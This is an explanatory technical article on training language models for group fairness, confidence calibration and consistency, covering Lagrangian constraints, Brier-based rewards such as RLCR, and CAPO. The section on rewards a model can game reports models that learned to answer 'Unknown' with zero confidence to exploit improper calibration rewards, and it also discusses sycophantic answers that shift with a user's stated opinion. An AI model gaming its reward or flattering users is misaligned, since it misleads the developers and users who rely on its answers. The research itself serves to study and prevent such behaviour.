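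Finally, moving a spam filter's threshold doesn't change the messages it classifies, so the old labels and probabilities still apply. But training a chatbot changes its answers. The model that estimates whether they are right must then judge answers unlike those the raters saw, and a threshold that suited the old answers may not suit the new ones.

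## Group fairness constraints

Like F1, most statistical tests for discrimination depend on a few rates calculated over many decisions. They compare how often members of different groups get a loan, a job interview or some other benefit. Suppose a lender's chatbot approves or refuses small loans, and its developers want it to treat two groups of applicants fairly. There are two standard definitions they could use:

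- **Demographic parity:** the chatbot approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- **Equalised odds:** the chatbot approves the same share of each group's applicants who would repay, and the same share of each group's applicants who wouldn't.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of a US employment guideline that every group's selection rate be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt and colleagues, 2016) proposed equalised odds to fix two flaws in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity.

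Suppose ten people from each group apply. Eight people in group 1 would repay, but only four in group 2 would, including Maya. The table shows four policies, all of which refuse Maya.

| Policy | Approved among those who would repay (group 1, group 2) | Approved among those who wouldn't | Approved overall | Demographic parity? | Equalised odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8, 3 of 4 | 0 of 2, 3 of 6 | 6 of 10, 6 of 10 | Yes | No |
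| B | 6 of 8, 3 of 4 | 1 of 2, 3 of 6 | 7 of 10, 6 of 10 | No | Yes |
| C | 4 of 8, 2 of 4 | 1 of 2, 3 of 6 | 5 of 10, 5 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 8 of 8, 2 of 4 | 0 of 2, 0 of 6 | 8 of 10, 2 of 10 | No | No |

A rater who knew that Maya would have repaid could correctly mark refusing her as a mistake. But the mistake is the same under all four policies, so the rater can't tell from it whether the chatbot satisfies either definition.

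### Putting a price on the gap

Agarwal and colleagues found a way to train for such constraints using ordinary labels on single cases. Suppose 200 people now apply, 100 from each group. In group 1, 40 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 40 have a 20% chance. In group 2, 30 have a 90% chance, 50 have a 40% chance and 20 have a 10% chance. The lender makes an error if it approves someone who won't repay or refuses someone who would.

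To make as few errors as possible, the lender should approve everyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying. It then errs in 21% of cases, but approves 60% of group 1 and only 30% of group 2. To close this gap, the developers can use the following procedure:

1. **Write the constraint with a price.** Instead of the error rate alone, minimise the error rate + λ · (a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two groups' approval rates. The price λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how much a violation of the constraint counts.
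2. **Turn the price into costs for single decisions.** If group 1 makes up a share p₁ of applicants and group 2 a share p₂, each approval in group 1 costs an extra λ/p₁ and each approval in group 2 gets a discount of λ/p₂.
3. **Train a classifier** to minimise the total cost.
4. **Measure the gap** in approval rates over the whole sample.
5. **Adjust the price.** Raise λ if group 1's approval rate is higher and lower it if group 2's is higher. Then go back to step 2.

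This resembles the cost-weighted method for F1, except that the costs depend on the applicant's group. Each group is half of the applicants, so the extra cost and the discount are both 2λ. Approving a member of group 1 who has probability s of repaying has an expected cost of 1 − s + 2λ, and refusing them has an expected cost of s. The lender should therefore approve members of group 1 if s is above 0.5 + λ, and members of group 2 if s is above 0.5 − λ.

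The table shows two rounds in which λ changes by half of the measured gap. Agarwal and colleagues use a different update rule, but it moves λ in the same direction.

| Round | λ | Thresholds (group 1, group 2) | Approval rates | Gap | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50%, 50% | 60%, 30% | +30 points | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 65%, 35% | 60%, 80% | −20 points | 0.05 |

With λ at 0.05, the thresholds are 55% and 45%, and the third classifier makes the same decisions as the first.

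### Why the answer is a mixture

Adjusting λ overshoots equal approval rates because 50 people in group 2 have the same 40% chance of repaying. The lender refuses all of them if λ is below 0.1 and approves all of them if it is above. If the lender uses one threshold for each group, it can equalize approval rates only by approving everyone or no one, and both options have error rates above 45%.

A random choice between the two classifiers does much better. If the lender uses the second classifier for 60% of applicants and the first for 40%, it approves 60% of each group and errs in 24% of cases. This works because each group's approval rate is decomposable, so the mixture's rate is the weighted average of the two classifiers' rates.

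The procedure finds these weights by itself. Apart from a factor of one half, λ is the running total of all past gaps, so if it stays within bounds over many rounds, the gaps must average nearly zero. Gaps of +30 and −20 points average zero only if they occur in a ratio of two to three. Agarwal and colleagues therefore return a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. They prove that this mixture comes within ν of the best solution after a number of rounds that grows with 1/ν² and only slowly with the number of constraints.

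Equalised odds works the same way but needs one adjustment for applicants who would repay and another for those who wouldn't. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two options. The method doesn't work for calibration because it needs groups that stay the same when the classifier changes, and the set of answers stated with 60% confidence changes with the classifier.

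### What the price adds to a label

The labels in this procedure record only whether each applicant repaid. The Lagrange multiplier on the fairness constraint adds information about the rest of the sample. Its sign shows which group needs more approvals, and its final size shows how much accuracy the lender must give up to narrow the gap between groups a little further.

At λ = 0.1, each approval in group 2 gets a discount of 0.2, which equals the expected loss from approving one of the 50 people with a 40% chance of repaying (0.6 − 0.4). If those 50 people had a 45% chance instead, λ would be 0.05 and the discount for every approval in group 2 would fall to 0.1. A rater looking at one application can't work out the discount, because it depends on both groups' approval rates and sizes, and on the repayment chances of the other applicants whose decisions could be changed with the least expected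 loss.

### Changing the decisions afterwards

Hardt and colleagues adjust the trained classifier's decisions without changing the classifier itself. In the simplest version, which *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) describes, a linear program chooses how often to reverse a decision, based only on the applicant's group and the original decision. Applied to the first classifier above, it would reverse 43% of the refusals in group 2. Both groups would then have a 60% approval rate, but the error rate would be 26.6% instead of 24%, because some of the reversals would approve people with a 10% chance of repaying. If the lender has kept the estimated chances, it can do better by setting a separate threshold for each group and randomising at the threshold where necessary, which in this example produces the mixture with a 24% error rate.

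Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with post-processing on four data sets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Post-processing left gaps between groups that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than their method did at a similar gap. It also requires each person's group when making a decision, whereas their method requires it only during training. Nearly all the methods they tested reduced the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy.

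### Prices in preference training

Developers of language models already use adjustable weights on constraints to limit harmful answers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which the reward for each response is a weighted sum of the ordinary scores plus a score for each constraint multiplied by an adjustable weight, λ. Training alternates between improving the policy with the current λ values and adjusting those values according to how far the policy violates the constraints.

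*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) does this without a separate reward model. Its algorithm first trains a model with DPO on ordinary preferences. In each later round, it trains a policy using the current penalty weight, estimates that policy's average cost from yes-or-no feedback on its responses, and updates the weight. Each piece of feedback covers a single response, and only the algorithm uses the average.

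The salary chatbot could use the same loop. The score that averages to the pay gap (plus twice the figure when the user is Greg, minus twice the figure when the user is Emily) fails as a fixed target but can work as a constraint. The developers can subtract λ times this score from the reward, raising λ while Greg's average is higher and lowering it when Emily's is higher. With many users, this would equalise the average figures for men and women, although two equally qualified people could still get different advice.

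A mixture of separately trained models is also less necessary for a chatbot. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for any given λ already randomises, so a small change in λ shifts its answers gradually instead of switching 50 decisions at once. As before, the exact guarantees don't extend to neural networks.

### Fairness in reward models

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested reward models on expert-written texts associated with different demographic groups, so it did not need the same prompts for every group. All the reward models showed statistically significant differences between groups, although those that did best on standard tests tended to be fairer. These differences count as unfairness only if the groups' texts were equally good, an assumption that is easier to accept for expert writing than for text in general.

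Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train the reward model itself with penalties on group differences. They treat each pair of responses as a classification problem in which the reward model assigns a probability to the response the rater preferred. Their version of demographic parity requires the average of this probability to be the same in every group. They also define versions of equalised odds and of a constraint that allows differences based on permitted attributes, such as age in a teaching chatbot.

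The reward models were trained on PRISM, a preference dataset that records raters' backgrounds, and tested on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. On questions without enough information to answer, the demographic parity version reduced the bias score of Google's Gemma-2-2b from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. For two other small models, bias scores fell from about 12 to 9. These comparisons are with the original language models, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data rather than the constraint. The constraint's own effect is clearer on census data about employment, where the gap was 3.7 percentage points for an unconstrained classifier and 0.7 with the constraint, though with wide margins of error.

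A reward model can also satisfy the constraint while rewarding unequal advice. Suppose raters prefer the higher salary figure for Greg and the lower one for Emily. A reward model that gives the preferred answer a 75% probability in both cases fully satisfies this version of demographic parity, yet it rewards telling Greg to ask for more than Emily does. Choi and colleagues prove that training on their reward makes the final policy no less fair than training on an ordinary one, up to a small error. This doesn't guarantee equal treatment, and in their main tests they used the reward model to pick among answers, not to train a new policy.

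Lagrange multipliers can also help before a reward model is trained. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses them to combine several workers' labels so that the result satisfies demographic parity within a chosen tolerance. This corrects a gap between groups that a majority vote on each example would leave in place.

### Comparing answers to different names

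The 2024 name study by Eloundou and colleagues covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six language models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*. GPT-4o read pairs of responses to the same request under different names and judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The rate of harmful stereotypes averaged less than 0.1% across domains and tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had the highest rates, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

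OpenAI has since made a harder version of this test part of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, each conversation starts with a user giving a name such as Brian or Ashley and then making a request, such as "Write a fairytale." The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the difference in biased answers between male and female names. Dividing by ten may understate the bias of newer models, since prompts that exposed GPT-4o-mini's biases won't necessarily expose theirs.

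A low rate of harmful stereotypes doesn't rule out the salary gaps that Born and colleagues found. A grader who sees $150,000 and $156,000 in one pair of responses could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. The pattern becomes clear only when someone averages the figures over many responses.

### Similar people, different odds

Group constraints can seem unfair to individuals. In the 24% mixture, two members of group 2 with the same 40% chance of repaying can get different decisions, and the lender would always refuse a member of group 1 with that chance. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects to both results in post-processing. It also objects to the jumps in approval probability at each threshold, and proposes making the probability rise gradually with the score.

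That would help people just below a threshold, but the two groups could still face different odds of approval at the same score. A defender of the constraint could reply that equal scores don't always mean equal merit, since a lender with little data on group 2 may underestimate its members' chances of repaying. This is a good reason to check the scores. If they are accurate, though, the lender has to choose between equal approval rates and equal treatment of equally risky applicants.

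The definitions can also conflict with each other. Suppose equalised odds holds, so that the lender approves a share t of those who would repay and a share f of those who wouldn't, in both groups. If b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who would repay, the gap in overall approval rates is

(t − f) · (b₁ − b₂)

If the groups repay at different rates, this is zero only when t equals f, meaning people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who wouldn't. Policy C in the first table satisfies both definitions by approving half of each category.

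Developers can reduce the conflict by allowing a small gap. In the example with 200 applicants, the four-fifths guideline would require a 48% approval rate in group 2 instead of 60%, and the error rate would be 22.8% instead of 24%. But mathematics can't determine how large a gap is acceptable or which definition matters more.

### When nobody knows the user's group

All these methods require group labels, at least during training, and chatbot users often don't say which group they belong to. Choi and colleagues suggest using recorded attributes, a separate classifier, or a language model that infers them from the prompt. The last two would make mistakes. Suppose the groups are equally large and either one assigns 20% of each group's members to the other group. If these mistakes are independent of the chatbot's decisions, the measured gap will be 60% of the true gap. Closing the measured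 gap would then also close the true one, but a measured gap of 3 points would mean a true gap of 5.

However, the mistakes may well be related to the decisions. If a chatbot responds to names and the system also infers gender from names, training could equalise the answers for typically male and female names while missing differences that depend on other clues. Auditors avoid the problem of unknown groups by choosing the names themselves, but they also miss these differences. OpenAI acknowledges that many users don't share their names and that other information about them probably affects ChatGPT's fairness too.

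## Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration has no fixed groups, so developers can't train it with adjustable penalties. But if someone can check whether each answer is right, calibration is easier to train than equal approval rates, because developers can score each answer with one fixed rule.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort the answers into bins (usually ten) by stated confidence and find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

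A model can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 history questions and gets 45 of the 50 easy ones right and 25 of the 50 hard ones, or 70% overall. If it states 70% confidence every time, all its answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 70%, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but never uses it to decide a comparison.

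### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does reflect the difference. It is the average of (q − z)², where q is the stated confidence and z is the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this average splits into three parts. Take all the answers stated with the same confidence q, and let a be their accuracy. Their average squared gap is (q − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over all levels of confidence, with A as the overall accuracy, gives

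Brier score = average of (q − a)² − average of (a − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first term measures calibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the stated confidences separate answers that are likely to be right from answers that aren't. The third depends only on the overall accuracy, or base rate. Here are three ways the history chatbot could state its confidence:

| Confidence on easy and hard questions | ECE | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
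|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 100% and 80% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The third chatbot gives lower confidence on hard questions, but it is so overconfident that its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the chatbot that always gives 70%.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score is decomposable. In the mixture test that ECE failed, both policies stated 60% confidence, but one was right 80% of the time and the other 40%. Their Brier scores are 0.20 and 0.28, and their even mixture scores 0.24, exactly the average.

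### Why honesty pays

For a single answer with probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. A scoring rule like this one, where stating the true probability gives the best expected result, is called proper. Each answer is either right or wrong, so p is best understood as the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart. A checker who marks one answer at a time never needs to know that share. Training includes many such cases, and the confidence that minimises the average penalty across them is the rate at which the model was right.

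Using the Brier penalty as the whole reward would be a mistake, because the base-rate term is also zero for a model that is always wrong. A chatbot that answers every question with nonsense and states 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for being right:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) scores an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². When p is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for reporting 100% and 0.45 for reporting 50%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving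 the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier penalty here. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus λ, and consider an honest model whose chance of being right goes up slightly. It collects the bonus a little more often. It also pays the penalty for a right answer a little more often, and the penalty for a wrong answer less often. Its stated confidence changes too, but that has almost no effect because the confidence was already the best one. Becoming more accurate therefore pays only if

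(penalty if right) − (penalty if wrong) ≤ λ

at every level of confidence. For the Brier penalty the left-hand side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The logarithmic penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, and the difference between them has no upper limit. At 1% confidence, being right costs 4.6 points more than being wrong. If the model's best guess has a 1% chance of being right, it earns more by giving an answer that it knows is wrong.

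### Rewards that a model can game

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem. A right answer with stated confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q), where f and g can be any functions. If honesty is optimal, and raising q never lowers f or raises g, the only other necessary condition is that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as q approaches zero. When the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier penalty, a right answer earns 1 − k in that limit and a wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1.

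They also trained models on rewards that do not meet the condition. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems (DeepMath) and on questions about a set of documents from which some had been removed (HotpotQA-Modified).

| Reward | Meets the condition? | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
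| Correctness − Brier penalty (RLCR) | Yes | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier penalty | No | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic penalty | No | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × logarithmic penalty | Only above 0.5% confidence | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Brier penalty alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, an honest model's expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%, so in theory the model will give up on the questions it would probably get wrong. On HotpotQA-Modified, it lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. Some of the models that gamed their reward had learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy, and Tan and colleagues don't settle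 exactly when the problem appears.

Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so a wrong answer loses 3 points when t is 75%. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The model learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold from a single quiz. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward always meets their condition if it averages the quiz over many thresholds and counts the model as answering wherever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. RLCR's reward is one such average, with more weight on low thresholds.

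Developers can choose other weights if they prefer a model to err in one direction. The Brier penalty is the same for overstating and understating by 20 points, while some rewards in the same family penalize overstating more. In most of the experiments, models trained on those rewards were less overconfident.

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. They tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in training.

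| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier score | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty about every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated this calibration error, while accuracy fell by about one point. But a model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of the improvement in Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, therefore came from no longer claiming certainty,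 and only a little came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR's ECE is still high on unfamiliar data, at 0.21. When they sampled the model repeatedly on the same question, it sometimes gave incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

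*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with other models trained on mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR halved ECE on mathematics from 0.32 to 0.16 and lowered accuracy by less than a point. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ECE fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, and accuracy was 52.1% with RLCR, compared with 59.5% with the correctness reward. By the theorem, the best policy under RLCR gives up no accuracy, but training can stop well short of that policy. Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. It recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

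### Why GRPO can put wrong answers on top

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, measure confidence by the average log-probability per token that a model gives to its own response, rather than by the confidence it states. This number isn't a probability of being right, so ECE doesn't apply to it. They use AUC instead, which here is the chance that a right response gets higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question. As they trained models on mathematics with GRPO, accuracy rose and AUC steadily fell.

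Part of the explanation is algebra. Let s be a response's confidence and R its reward, 1 or 0. In the version of GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the update for a given group of G responses follows the gradient of

Σ (R_i − mean R) · s_i = (1/G) · Σ over pairs of (R_i − R_j)(s_i − s_j)

Pairs with equal rewards drop out, leaving the sum of the gaps t = s_right − s_wrong over all pairs of a right and a wrong response, so GRPO in effect minimises the pairwise loss −t. This surrogate is not sound for AUC, because multiplying every s by ten makes the loss ten times better without changing the order of any two responses.

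The loss can improve while the order gets worse. Suppose the model has one right and one wrong response to each of two questions, with gaps of 3 and 0.5. Both pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 1. An update then changes the gaps to 6 and −0.5. The total gap grows from 3.5 to 5.5, so the loss −t improves, but AUC drops to 0.5.

Wang and colleagues replace −t with the logistic loss, which is sound for AUC:

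loss = log(1 + e^(−t/τ))

With τ at 1, this loss rises from 0.52 to 0.98 in the example, so it would penalize the update. Its gradient weights each pair by σ(−t/τ), up to a constant. With τ at 0.5, the value used for the larger model, a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 gets a weight of 0.12, and a wrongly ordered pair with the same gap gets 0.88. These weights change with the model's own probabilities, so the reward depends on the policy.

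The method, calibration-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), also excludes right responses to which the original model gave a very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it gave a very high probability, since they may contain only a small slip. Without this filter, accuracy stalled or fell, but adding the filter to ordinary GRPO didn't improve AUC. On the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, CAPO raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.79 for a model with 7 billion parameters, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better. When the final answer was chosen by a confidence-weighted vote over 16 responses to each question, accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 competitions was 38.3%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO. That gain is about three problems, since the two competitions have only 60 in total.

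The proof shows that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve AUC, but it doesn't show that AUC must fall. Wang and colleagues attribute the observed fall to overfitting on easy problems, which makes the model more confident in right and wrong responses alike. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee calibration. A model that stated 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would have a perfect AUC but be badly overconfident.

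### When preferences replace the answer key

RLCR and CAPO both require a label for whether each answer is right. In ordinary preference training, raters say only which response they prefer, and a well-judged "I'm not sure" can look like a weakness. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model's average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for statements with expressions of doubt. In the human choices the paper examined, people similarly disfavored expressions of doubt but did not favor added certainty.

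*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models more directly by adding random confidence scores to two copies of the same response, from 0 to 3 out of 10 in one copy and from 7 to 10 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when raters had rejected the response. Language models with preference training also gave mostly high confidence scores, while the versions from before that training used more of the scale.

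Preference training doesn't always increase calibration error. In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26, but only because accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and so moved closer to the model's stated confidence, which stayed near 100%. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the stated confidence of several preference-trained models was often better calibrated than the probabilities they gave to their answers.

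Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. The first trains the reward model on extra pairs, in which high confidence wins if raters chose the response and low confidence wins if they rejected it. The second removes the stated confidence s from the response, scores what is left, and uses

reward = score + 2 · (score − recent average score) · (s − 0.5)

On a set of common-sense questions, ordinary preference training left Llama 3 8B with an ECE of 0.17. The first repair reduced it to 0.12 and the second to 0.05, with accuracy between 76% and 77% in all three cases. But the second repair's reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it is linear in the stated confidence s. The confidence that maximizes it is 100% when the answer's expected score is above the recent average and 0% when it is below. The model can be calibrated at intermediate confidences only if training stops before it learns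 to report these extremes.

An AI judge could replace the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI built a judge that estimates the probability that a solution is right, and calibrated it on 1,024 labelled responses. Using the judge raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% using the answer key. But on problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge's estimates averaged 28%, while only 17% of the solutions were right. A model trained with such a judge in RLCR would learn to state 28% too, because a proper scoring rule teaches a model to predict whatever verdicts it receives.

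### Long answers

Readers learn little from a single confidence score for a long answer. If a biography contains 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 12%. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) therefore trains a model to break its answer into separate claims and state a confidence for each.

They first tried adding a Brier term for every claim to the GRPO reward, but about 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9. They attribute this partly to most claims being right as training went on, which pushed up confidence for all claims. They also note that GRPO compares whole responses that make different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were right and hardly reflected how well the confidences fitted them.

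Their solution is to train confidence and accuracy separately. Another model edits the confidences in a response to fit the facts without changing the claims, and DPO then trains on the original and edited versions as a pair. A final stage rewards correct claims without updating the parts of the response that state confidence. On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.621 for the best version that trained both together. At 0.667, a wrong claim still gets higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time. ECE was almost the same for the two methods, at 0.136 and 0.143. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also separates the two goals, for short mathematical answers, and reports better calibration with accuracy maintained or improved on models from two families.

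Checking every claim takes a lot of work. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the confidences of the individual claims into one number, either their product or the lowest of them, and trains on that. But one number can't determine how confident the model should be in each claim. Confidences of 90% and 50% have the same product as 50% and 90%, so the model can learn which claim is doubtful only from the variety of answers in training.

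### Questions without an answer key

Liu and Wang's training also rewards the model for making only claims that someone could verify. That suits biographies, but many questions people ask chatbots have no verifiable answer, or have several. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) handles questions with several good answers by having the model list a few, each with its own confidence and Brier penalty. In its medical test, a list of three diagnoses contained an average of 0.77 correct ones, against 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR, although the first diagnosis on the list was right less often (43% against 55%). The method still requires a list of the correct diagnoses.

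No such list exists for a contested question, such as whether $156,000 is a reasonable salary for Greg to ask for. Developers could ask a random rater each time and treat the verdict as the outcome. If 60% of raters think the figure is reasonable, the Brier penalty will train the chatbot to state 60% confidence. That is the correct probability that the next rater will find the figure reasonable, but a user would probably take it as the chance that the advice is good.

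## Consistency across related cases

Developers don't need to know the right salary for Greg to see that his answer doesn't match Emily's. Pres and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general training goal, which often doesn't require known correct answers.

### Scoring two answers together

Take two related prompts, x₁ and x₂, and a response to each, y₁ and y₂. A consistency function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) scores all four together, and the goal is to maximise its average,

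E( φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) )

where the policy writes each response without seeing the other prompt.

Pres and colleagues build φ from two conditions, R and S. R determines which prompts are related, and S determines how the responses to related prompts must fit together. φ is −1 if the prompts meet R but the responses fail S, and 0 otherwise.

For sycophancy, two prompts are related if they ask the same question but reveal different opinions, and their responses must mean the same thing. Suppose two users ask whether vitamin C prevents colds. One says she swears by it, and the other says he thinks it's a myth. If the chatbot tells her that some trials found a benefit and tells him that most found none, φ is −1, even though both replies could be true.

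Developers could train on φ directly by giving it to both responses as their reward, so that the reward for Emily's answer depends on how the policy treats Greg. Pres and colleagues compare this to a cooperative game in which each prompt is a player and all players get the same payoff. They also suggest holding one response fixed while training the other, which is simpler and roughly what most existing methods do.

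### The same answer or the right change

Some changes to a prompt should leave the response unchanged, which Pres and colleagues call invariance. For example, a salary figure should stay the same when only the applicant's name changes. They use the term equivariance for cases where the response should change in a matching way. If the job moves from Cleveland to San Francisco, the salary figure should go up, and by the same amount for Emily as for Greg.

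The right change can be hard to specify. In Pres and colleagues' example, the model judges whether statements are true, and it must give opposite verdicts on two contradictory statements. The statements are that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Both are false, so a well-informed model would reject both and get a φ of −1. The rule works in their example because they suppose the model has just learned the first statement as a new fact. A general rule should allow the model to reject both statements but not to accept both.

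Requiring the same answer can also be too strict. A chatbot that flips a fair coin to choose between $150,000 and $156,000 for every applicant treats Emily and Greg identically, but its φ averages −0.5. Developers who want only equal chances have to compare how often each applicant gets each answer.

### Consistent but useless

A chatbot that tells everyone, including surgeons and cashiers, to ask for a salary of $150,000 never violates the invariance rule, and neither does one that refuses every request. Both get a perfect φ of 0. Requiring answers to change when they should rules out some of these policies, since a constant figure can't rise with the cost of living.

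Pres and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They propose adding φ to an ordinary training goal, with a weight λ:

ordinary reward + λ · E(φ)

Alternatively, developers could apply consistency training to a finished model and penalise large departures from the original. Both remedies leave a trade-off. If λ is small, the model keeps any inconsistency that earns enough ordinary reward, and if it is large, the model may become rigid on tasks where context should matter. Pres and colleagues leave open when consistency starts to do more harm than good.

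### Training on clean and altered prompts

Most methods start with a clean prompt and an altered copy that adds something the model should ignore, such as the user's preference for answer A. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output:

1. Give the starting model the clean prompt and record its response, y.
2. Train the model to give the same response to the altered prompt, x, by minimising −log π(y | x).

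The second step uses one prompt and one target response, so it is ordinary per-example training. The starting model supplies the answer that both prompts should get. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced the method (BCT) and found that training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others. BCT doesn't need correct answers, but it does need a clean prompt, which sometimes doesn't exist. For example, a model can be biased towards the first option in a list, and no version of the prompt avoids this because some option always has to come first.

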